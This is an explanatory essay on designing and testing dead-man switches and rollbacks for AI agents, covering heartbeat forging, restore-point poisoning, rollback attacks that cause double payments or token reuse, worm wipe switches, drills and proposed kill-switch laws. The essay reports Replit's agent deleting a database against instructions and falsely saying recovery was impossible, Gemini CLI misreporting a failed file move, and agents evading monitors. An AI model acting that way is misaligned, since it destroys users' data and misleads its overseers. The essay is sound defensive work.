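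Separate heartbeat channels help only if different people control them. If one administrator's account can switch off both, an attacker needs to steal only that account. It would be better to send one heartbeat over the office network and the other through a mobile provider.

The firm also limits the switch to two automatic rollbacks an hour and four a day. Beyond either limit, the switch still halts the environment, but an employee has to approve the rollback. The hourly limit allows for a malformed record, which can crash two runs before the controller sets it aside. Each rollback loses ten minutes of work, so an attacker can destroy at most 40 minutes of work a day through automatic rollbacks.

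The daily limit on rollbacks shouldn't apply to halts. If it did, an attacker could use it up with false alarms and then destroy the agent, and the agent's remaining processes could keep changing records. Without the limit, an attacker who can keep blocking the heartbeat can keep the job halted, but a halt preserves the work and alerts an employee.

### Forging the heartbeat

If the heartbeat is a plain message, anyone on the network can send it after destroying the agent. The usual defence is a digital signature, a value that the agent calculates from the message and a secret key. The detector can check the signature, but only someone with the key can produce it.

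A valid signature doesn't show when the agent signed the message. Suppose an attacker controls both of the firm's routes and passes on only one heartbeat every 25 seconds, just often enough to hold off the switch. In an hour the agent sends 720 heartbeats, and the attacker delivers 144 and keeps 576. The attacker can then destroy the agent and hold off the switch for another four hours by releasing the stored heartbeats at the same pace. Numbering the heartbeats wouldn't help, because the attacker can deliver them all in order.

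To prevent this, the detector can send the agent a new random number every few seconds and accept only a signed reply that contains it. The attacker then can't reuse a stored reply. Chen and colleagues' method, which measures lateness from the time each heartbeat was due, would also expose the delay. The firm's detector requires the number of finished records in the database to rise, so the attacker would have to fake those records as well.

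Signing heartbeats, like the other checks on them, doesn't reveal a takeover. But if each run gets a new key, a key stolen from an old run is useless.

If the agent's credentials allow it to change the timeout or turn off the detector, an intruder who obtains them can disable the switch without forging anything. The agent should therefore be unable to change the detector's settings, as with the "no way out" setting in Linux. This also guards against an agent that has its own reasons to prevent the switch from triggering.

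### Poisoning the restore point

An attacker who can change a saved state doesn't have to break into the environment, because the switch will install the changes later. TanStack, a collection of JavaScript tools, suffered a closely related attack on 11 May 2026. The saved state was a cache, a store of downloaded components that spares the next automated job from fetching them again. TanStack's *Postmortem* gives the sequence:

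1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated job tested it before anyone had approved it.
2. The test ran the attacker's code, which planted altered components in the cache. The job saved them under the name that the job for publishing new releases would look for.
3. Two minutes later, the attacker replaced the proposal with an empty one and closed it. The cache kept the altered components.
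4. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change. The release job restored the cache and ran the attacker's code, which took a temporary publishing credential from the computer's memory.

The attacker used this credential to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages on npm, the public library from which JavaScript programmers install shared code.

TanStack had tried to prevent this kind of attack by limiting the test job to read-only permissions, but saving the cache relied on a separate credential that the restriction didn't cover. Permission settings may not cover every way of writing to a restore point, so a firm that wants to know whether its agent can alter one should try to do so with the agent's credentials.

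Signing restore points would not have stopped the attack. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) points out that the malicious packages carried valid proof that TanStack's own release process had built them. That process did build them, but with the attacker's code inside it. Similarly, a signature can show that nobody has changed a restore point since it was saved, but not that the restore point was sound at the time.

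TanStack responded by deleting every cache entry in all its GitHub repositories. That was reasonable for a cache, since the original components are still available elsewhere. The firm can't download its customer records again, so it needs restore points that predate an intrusion. It copies its snapshots to a separate account where nobody, including its administrators, can delete them for 30 days. The agent's changes add entries to the log of old values, but the agent can't edit or remove any entries.

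### Leading a drone away

An attacker can also exploit a switch that works as designed. A drone that loses its radio link may fly home by satellite navigation, so an attacker who jams the radio and then imitates the satellite signals can influence where the drone goes.

Noh and colleagues (2019), in *Tractor Beam*, studied a related failsafe, the one that takes over when a drone loses its satellite position. They examined how consumer drones behaved when they lost and regained their position, then designed false satellite signals to suit each type. In field tests and simulations covering four popular models, they could steer the drones in a chosen direction. They wanted to protect places such as airports from intruding drones. False signals can lead a drone away from the site, whereas jamming alone may leave it hovering there.

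Encrypting the radio link doesn't prevent an attack with false satellite signals, because the attacker isn't using that link. A drone can compare its satellite position with data from its cameras and motion sensors, and stop relying on the satellites if they disagree. False signals that shift the position gradually are harder to catch this way. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, has also introduced navigation messages that a receiver can authenticate. This helps only drones that check them, and it doesn't by itself stop an attacker from rebroadcasting genuine signals. It is unclear how far manufacturers have changed the failsafes themselves.

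The designer of a safe state should assume that an attacker may choose when the switch triggers and may control some of the information it then relies on.

### Getting paid twice

Restoring an AI agent creates a similar opening, because the restored agent doesn't remember what it did after the restore point. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, call attacks that exploit this "semantic rollback attacks". In their main example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to a man named Bob, who controls one of the services the agent uses:

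1. The agent makes up a reference number for the payment, and the bank sends the money.
2. The agent asks Bob's service to confirm the receipt. The service returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent.
3. The software that runs the agent automatically restores it to a checkpoint saved before the payment.
4. The agent makes the payment again, with a new reference number. The bank treats it as a new payment, so Bob now has $1,000.

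Bob can repeat this and earn another $500 from every crash. Each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records because it has its own reference number.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack with Claude Code, a program for running AI agents, and the language model Qwen3-32B. The simulated bank rejected any payment whose reference number it had already processed. Duplicate payments occurred in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without a restore.

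They attribute the result to the language model generating each request afresh. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change the wording even when the model's randomness setting is zero.

The experiment is convincing evidence that restoring an agent can defeat a bank's duplicate check, but weaker evidence that language models are the cause. An ordinary program that generated a random reference number, crashed before saving it and restarted would also generate a different one. A comparison with such a program would have shown whether the language model mattered. In either case, the remedy is to choose the reference number before the payment and store it outside the restored state.

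Accidental versions of the problem are common. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 programs for building or running agents and found user reports of repeated or leftover effects for all of them, including emails sent twice and customers charged more than once. None of the 12 guaranteed that an action would take effect exactly once.

### Using an approval twice

The other attack in *ACRFence* requires a dishonest employee instead of a dishonest payee. A customer named Alice asks a company to delete her data, and a manager approves the request by issuing a single-use token. The agent deletes the data. The employee then uses the software's rewind feature to return the agent to just after the approval. The agent has the token again and no memory of using it, so the employee tells it to delete Bob's data.

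Whether this works depends on how the server checks the token. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a server that checked only the token's signature accepted the reused token in both trials. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. Two trials is a very small sample, but the result follows almost directly from the design, since a server with no record of used tokens cannot detect reuse.

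The server's own records also have to survive a restore. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which restoring the database from a snapshot brought back a single-use token that had been valid when Vault took the snapshot.

Tying each approval to a particular action and target would also help. An approval to delete Alice's data would then be useless for deleting Bob's, even on a server that had lost its list of used tokens.

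### The proposed defence

ACRFence is the name of the defence that Zheng and colleagues propose. Like Planarian, it relies on a proxy, which records every irreversible action in a log that the restore doesn't affect. After a restore, a separate language model compares each new request with the log. It ignores details that naturally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and looks at those that express intent, such as the amount and the recipient. The proxy then does one of the following:

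- If the request means the same as an earlier one, the proxy returns the earlier response without repeating the action.
- If the request differs in substance, for example because it names another recipient, the proxy blocks it and displays the earlier entry. The request can go ahead only as part of an explicitly declared new branch of work.
- If the request would reuse a spent credential, the proxy warns the agent before it tries.

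Unlike fixed rules, this doesn't require anyone to specify in advance which details matter for each new tool. A restored agent may also have a good reason to do something different, which the declared branch allows.

But Zheng and colleagues didn't implement the defence, so they have shown only that the attacks work. They acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be deceived by an attacker. Two genuine invoices from one supplier for the same amount would be a hard case. If the model mistook the second for a duplicate, the supplier wouldn't be paid for it, and if the model missed a real duplicate, the supplier would be paid twice. A rule based on invoice numbers would distinguish the two cases without a model. Such a rule seems preferable where a number exists, with the model as a fallback for actions that lack one.

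### Malware with its own dead-man switch

Attackers have also built dead-man switches that destroy the environment instead of restoring it. In November 2025, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) called Shai-Hulud infected packages on npm. It stole passwords and access tokens, posted them in public GitHub repositories, and used any npm tokens it found to infect more packages.

GitLab (2025) found that the worm would overwrite and delete a user's files if it could access neither GitHub nor npm. Revoking one token might not trigger this, because the worm would first search GitHub for a working token stolen from another victim. GitLab warned that if GitHub deleted the worm's repositories or npm revoked the stolen tokens in bulk, thousands of infected computers could destroy their users' files at the same time.

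That warning depends on how often the worm checks its access. GitLab describes continuous monitoring, but the code it published checks once each time the worm runs. Unit 42 (2025), the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, instead describes the deletion as a fallback for when the worm can't steal anything or has nowhere to send it. If that is right, a mass takedown would mainly endanger computers where the worm ran afterwards. A computer with nothing worth stealing could also lose its files even if no one had revoked the worm's access.

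The version behind the TanStack compromise had a clearer dead-man switch. According to Semgrep, a security software company, it installed a separate program that contacted GitHub with the stolen token every 60 seconds. If GitHub refused the token, the program deleted everything in the user's home folder. GitHub's acceptance of the token was the sign of life, and the switch protected the thief's access.

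Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes the same check in source code that appeared publicly on 12 May 2026, though Akamai couldn't be certain this code was identical to the code that hit TanStack. *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, by the software company Infinum, adds that the program kept checking for 24 hours.

The worm could also post a message warning that revoking the token would wipe the owner's computer. It would do so only if its main servers were unreachable, so Semgrep found only two such messages, which were probably the attackers' own tests. Most victims would therefore have had no warning to deter them from revoking the token and triggering the wipe.

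A similar worm appeared in August 2026 and spread to more than 440 npm packages. Marinho (2026) explains in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* that if GitHub refused the token, the worm's monitoring program would carry out instructions that the attacker supplied and could change remotely. Victims couldn't know in advance whether the program would delete their files, infect the computer again or do nothing.

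### Isolate first, revoke later

The usual first response to a stolen token is to revoke it, because the thief can keep using it until then. With these worms, revoking the token caused the refusal that set off the switch.

In its postmortem, dated 11 May, TanStack strongly recommended that anyone who had installed an affected version replace their credentials. In its security advisory, reproduced in the vulnerability database OSV as *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), it told them to do so immediately. Neither document mentioned the switch, so someone who followed the advice promptly on an infected computer could have lost their files.

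Marinho recommends a different order:

1. Disconnect the computer from the network, but leave it switched on. Without a connection GitHub can't refuse the token, so the switch doesn't trigger, and the evidence in memory survives.
2. Copy the evidence, since the monitoring program deletes itself after about 24 hours.
3. Stop the monitoring program and remove what the worm installed.
4. Revoke the npm token first, to stop the worm from spreading, and then the other credentials.
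5. Check what the thief did with them.

Marinho also advises rebuilding any computer on which the worm definitely ran, because a list of known traces may be incomplete.

The weakness of this order is the delay before the fourth step, because disconnecting the victim's computer doesn't stop a thief who already has a copy of the token. By Marinho's reasoning, revoking the token should be safe as soon as the computer is offline, provided it stays offline until someone has cleaned or rebuilt it. For a credential that gives access to a customer database, it seems better to revoke at that point and collect the evidence afterwards.

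The main risk is that a second infected computer is monitoring the same token. Infinum prepared for this by telling all its engineers not to revoke tokens or stop suspicious programs until it had checked their computers. It then scanned every computer centrally and found none infected. Its warning about stopping programs may have been overcautious, since the only trigger described in the technical descriptions, including Infinum's own, is a refused token. Semgrep advised victims to stop the monitoring program before replacing their credentials.

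Isolating a machine can set off some hostile switches, however. The programs of 2026 triggered only on an explicit refusal, so unplugging a cable didn't affect them. But the worm of November 2025, as GitLab described it, would delete files when it lost access to both GitHub and npm, so disconnecting the computer could trigger it. Against a switch like that, pausing the infected machine before disconnecting it would be safer. This is easy with a virtual machine, but with a physical one the responder may have to cut the power and lose the evidence in memory.

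None of these analyses documents a case in which a hostile switch deleted a computer's files. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes harm from the TanStack compromise, but this was a ransom incident confined to the company's GitHub environment. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no deletions happened, because most of the analyses date from the first days of each attack, victims may not publicise their losses, and a deletion can destroy evidence of its cause. The evidence that the switches existed is strong, because several companies examined the code independently.

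### The firm's decision

Restoring the firm's agent could expose it to the same problem as Zheng and colleagues' agent. If a supplier can crash the agent after it makes an urgent payment, the next run might pay the supplier again. That run first checks the bank's list of completed payments, but a recent payment may not appear there yet. With up to four automatic rollbacks a day, the supplier could collect four extra payments, or $8,000.

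The payment program therefore keeps its own list of paid invoice numbers, which no rollback changes, and sends any second request for the same invoice to an employee. This slightly delays genuine instalments, but the supplier no longer gains anything from a crash.

The firm also has to protect its fencing numbers from its own restores. Suppose run 33 is lost and the switch registers number 34 with the database. If an employee then restores the whole server from a snapshot taken before that, the highest number on record goes back to 33, and the database would again accept a late write from the lost run. The same restore could make revoked credentials valid again. The firm therefore keeps lists of fencing numbers and revoked credentials on the detector's server, and after a restore the database must reload both before it accepts any changes.

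The firm's switch automatically revokes a lost run's credentials, which might trigger a hostile switch on the agent's computer. The firm therefore changes the order so that its switch disconnects the agent's computer first. If the hosting company doesn't confirm the disconnection within the 41 seconds before the rollback, the firm's switch revokes the credentials anyway.

This doesn't remove the danger completely, because the agent's lease expires after 30 seconds and an expired credential also produces a refusal. A longer lease would give an intruder more time with the customer records and the payment queue, which are worth far more than the agent's working files. So the firm keeps the lease at 30 seconds and stores only what it can replace on the agent's computer.

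## Testing the switch and judging whether it is worth having

A dead-man switch can stay broken for months without anyone noticing, because working and broken switches both do nothing while the agent is healthy. Customers complain within minutes when a web server fails, but a stopped detector or an empty backup causes no visible change until the agent is lost.

### How often to test

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for factories have a standard way to estimate this danger. The international standard IEC 61508 rates such systems by their average *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the system won't work when an emergency comes. For a single device with regular tests, the usual approximation is

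chance of failure on demand ≈ hidden failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a failure can happen at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. If a switch has one hidden failure in ten years (0.1 a year), yearly tests leave a 5% chance that it won't work when the agent is lost. Monthly tests cut this to about 0.4%.

The approximation holds only if hidden failures are rare and equally likely at any time, every test finds every failure, and repairs are immediate. It also treats the loss of the agent as unrelated to the failure of the switch, which is wrong if one power cut can destroy both.

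Perfect tests are the least realistic of these assumptions. Suppose a monthly test can find only 90% of hidden failures, and the rest remain until someone replaces the switch after five years. The chance of failure on demand is then

(0.09 × 1/12 ÷ 2) + (0.01 × 5 ÷ 2) ≈ 2.9%

Nearly all of this comes from failures that the test can't find, so a test that finds more of them would help far more than testing weekly. The approximation doesn't cover design faults present from the start, such as the pedal fault that the 90-day checks at Waterfall missed.

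IEC 61508 uses this measure for systems that face an emergency no more than once a year. The firm in the invented example loses its agent four times a year, so with yearly tests a real loss would often reveal a failure before the next test. With monthly tests the approximation is close and gives about one missed trigger in 60 years.

### Recoveries that surprised people

GitLab, which hosts software projects, had several ways to recover its main database in January 2017, and nearly all of them failed. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer trying to repair the standby copy of the database deleted files on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped after a second or two, but about 300 GB was already gone. The standby couldn't take over because the first step of the repair had been to wipe it.

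The daily backups didn't exist. The backup program was made for version 9.2 of the database software, but GitLab was running 9.6, so the program stopped with an error. The receiving mail server rejected the program's emails about the errors because they lacked the required authentication. GitLab could also have used disk snapshots, but it had never turned them on for its database servers because it assumed the other methods were enough.

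An engineer had copied the data about six hours earlier for an unrelated experiment, and that copy saved most of it. Without it, GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of changes. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test system that held it used slow, cheap disks. GitLab estimated that it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts, but the code was stored separately and survived.

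A single attempt to restore a backup would have exposed the fault, but GitLab concluded that nobody had tested the backups because nobody was responsible for them. It began taking hourly snapshots, and planned to automate restore tests and name an owner for the backups.

The alerts had a more general weakness. If a backup and its alert both fail, the result looks the same as success. It would be safer to give the backups a small dead-man switch of their own, in which each backup sends a message when it succeeds and a separate program raises the alarm if that message is missing.

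Vanlightly's *Remediation* retells an account of a July 2025 incident that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin posted on social media. An AI agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools, deleted Lemkin's production database although he had told it to change nothing. It then told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone for good. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it unexpectedly worked. Someone who believed the agent might have rebuilt the data by hand or overwritten what was still recoverable.

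Vanlightly also describes how Google's Gemini CLI, another AI agent, destroyed a user's files. The agent tried to create a folder, didn't register that the command had failed, and moved the files one by one to a place that didn't exist. It then found the old folder empty and reported that this stage was complete. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in the folder it had never created.

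Vanlightly argues that agents may be poor at repairing their own damage, because the mistake that caused it also undermines the repair. Both cases come from users' posts, so they don't show how common the problem is. They are still a good reason for the firm's employees not to rely on a replacement agent's opinion about what they can recover, and a recent drill is much better evidence.

### A full drill

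Few firms seem to run such drills. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down a running AI agent in real time. Kiteworks, which ran the survey, sells security software, so it has an interest in a high figure.

The firm runs its drill in a copy of its environment, where a small program stands in for the sales staff by editing six customer records a minute. The bank and mail server are simulated. GitLab takes a similar precaution with its test copy, removing the automatic notifications to other systems so that nobody sends real ones by accident.

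1. Destroy the agent partway through a batch by cutting the power to its machine. An orderly shutdown doesn't count, because a sign-off could keep the switch from acting. The step fails if the agent is still running anywhere, or if anything in the copy reaches the real bank.
2. Time the detection. The last heartbeat arrived up to 5 seconds before the power cut, so the switch should halt the environment 25 to 30 seconds after it. A halt before or after that window fails the step.
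3. Count the effects that arrive after the halt, and leave the copy running for a day so that scheduled jobs have time to start. The step fails if the database accepts a single write from the lost run after the switch has registered its new fencing number. It also fails if the simulated bank receives a queued payment from the unfinished batch.
4. Compare the restored state with the restore point. Every record that the lost run converted since the last confirmed batch should have its old value again, and every edit by the simulated staff should still be there. One exception of either kind fails the step, unless the record is on the switch's list of conflicts.
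5. List what the switch didn't restore, such as urgent payments, from the simulated bank's and mail server's own records. A payment that is still outstanding isn't a failure, but one missing from the list that employees receive is.
6. Start again, disable the detector and then destroy the agent. No rollback will follow, but the lost run's credentials should stop working within 30 seconds, and an employee should get an alert that the detector is down. The step fails if the credentials still work after that, or if no alert arrives within five minutes.

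Without the simulated edits, a switch that erased everybody's work would pass the fourth step. The alert in the last step has to come from a program that runs outside the detector's server and checks for a regular message from the detector. GitLab's rejected emails are a reason to check that the alert reaches a person.

A power cut is also the easiest loss to detect. In other drills the firm should freeze the agent's main work while its heartbeat continues, cut the network instead of the power, or pause a process and resume it after the rollback to see whether its late write succeeds.

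Results from Anthropic show why it is important to test with a variety of attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times against each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks escaped detection all ten times, and only eight were caught every time. A tester who repeated only one of those eight attacks could have concluded that the monitoring was perfect.

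Replaying a real incident takes less effort than a drill but is less informative. In one incident, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Axios reports OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but engineers who improve a monitor after an incident already know what it should have caught.

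Even varied drills can't prove that a switch is reliable. A switch that fails 5% of the time has a 54% chance of passing 12 drills in a row (0.95¹²). Being reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 5% would take about 60 drills without a failure, or five years of monthly tests. Drills are mainly useful for finding faults like GitLab's, which make recovery fail every time.

### The test of worth

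A switch is worth having if the damage it prevents after real losses exceeds the cost of its false triggers, its upkeep and the attacks it makes possible. The firm can compare these over a year:

losses × chance that the switch works × damage prevented per loss > (false triggers × cost of each) + upkeep + expected cost of attacks

The firm already assumes four losses a year, $100 of damage for each minute a loss goes unaddressed, and a cost of $300 for each false trigger. If an employee would take an hour on average to notice a loss without the switch, each loss would cause $6,000 of damage. With the switch, the 41-second wait before the rollback costs about $70, so the switch prevents about $5,930 of damage per loss.

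Suppose also that upkeep costs $12,000, mostly for engineers' time, and that there is a 2% chance each year of an attack through the switch that does $50,000 of damage.

| Item | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Damage prevented (4 × 99.6% × $5,930) | $23,600 |
| False triggers (1 × $300) | −$300 |
| Upkeep | −$12,000 |
| Attacks through the switch (2% × $50,000) | −$1,000 |
| Net benefit | $10,300 |

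The switch stops paying when false triggers use up what remains after upkeep and attacks:

($23,600 − $12,000 − $1,000) ÷ $300 ≈ 35 false triggers a year

The firm's current settings produce about one false trigger a year. A single network route and a 15-second timeout would have produced 36, roughly the point at which the firm would be better off without a switch. The practical limit is probably lower, because with 35 false triggers and four real losses a year, about nine triggers in ten would be mistakes, and employees might well start disabling the switch, as drivers did with their pedals.

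The limit also depends on how much the switch stops. In *AI Kill Switches*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) warn that a broader shutdown, such as cutting power to a whole data centre rather than a single chip, may cause more disruption. They accept that a broad shutdown may be justified, for example when an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, but advise looking for the least disruptive measure that would stop the incident. If each false trigger froze the firm's whole server instead of one batch of records, and cost $5,000, the switch would stop paying for itself at about two false triggers a year.

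The firm's case has weaker points than false triggers, however. If an employee would notice a lost agent within about 34 minutes without the switch, the switch costs more than it saves. The firm would also still have its payment queue, batches and log, which already limit the harm a lost agent can do. If they brought the damage below about $56 a minute, the switch would again cost more than it saves.

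The strongest argument for the switch is that the firm's job takes 20 hours, so part of it has to run at night, when the office is empty. A loss that nobody noticed for eight hours would cost $48,000, more than the switch costs in total over three years, so the firm keeps the switch. A firm whose staff watch the agent throughout could reasonably use an alarm instead.

The firm can use the same figures to decide how often to run drills. If employees repair the switch after every missed trigger, each hidden failure can spoil only one recovery. Hidden failures would therefore cost at most about $600 a year without drills (0.1 × $5,930) and about $100 with monthly drills. Moving from yearly to monthly drills saves at most $500 a year, or $45 for each of the 11 extra drills, so the firm automates the monthly drill and has engineers supervise a full one once a year.

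### What the proposed laws would require

A firm might also need a switch to comply with the law. The US Congress has several bills on AI shutdowns, but the most direct, the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would not require a dead-man switch. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. They would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users and shut it down.

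Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a step after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Serious incidents include a system resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal nobody intended, as well as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

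Loss of contact is not on that list. A system that deliberately silenced its monitor might qualify, but officials would still have to investigate and decide.

The bill doesn't require companies to undo a system's changes either. In the nearest provision, the department must consider requiring companies to be able to move work to "a backup system or an earlier version" of the technology. That would replace the AI system but wouldn't restore any customer records it had altered. A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model and the records of its activity, which would help it work out what to repair. The bill doesn't require regular drills. Officials would check that a company had carried out an order, but only after the emergency, which is too late to find a hidden fault before it matters.

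The US House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in mid-September that the House had one week left before a break lasting until after the midterm elections, which made quick action unlikely.

The two emergency-button bills also appear to describe kill switches. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced AI models sold in the United States. The companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to speed up the bill, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul argued that such an open-ended rule might cover medical software and search engines, and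 proposed a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

ITPro reports that Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September. Neither Anews nor ITPro mentions any duty to act when contact is lost or to roll anything back. On 12 November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described AI kill switches as something policymakers had proposed.

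Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to stop it. They studied cutting a data centre's electricity. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. A drill would reveal this problem in advance, but a legal power to order a shutdown would not.

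Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that California's governor has asked experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models, including independent checks that the shutoffs work.

Some current practices come closer to a dead-man switch than the bills do. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, a security researcher recommends giving agents credentials that expire after a set time, which is the idea behind a lease. Axios reports that when OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The default is therefore to pause, but a person still has to do it. OpenAI says it wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully automatic.

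The firm is far too small for the House bill to cover, but a kill-switch law could still affect it. If the government ordered the firm's AI provider to shut down its model, the firm's agent would stop converting records and trigger the switch. The switch would undo the unfinished batch and start a replacement agent, which would fail for the same reason. The bill would require the provider to notify users as far as practicable, but a notice might arrive after the 30-second timeout. The firm therefore adds a case to its drill in which the model is unavailable to every run. To pass, the switch must halt the job and alert an employee instead of repeatedly starting replacements.
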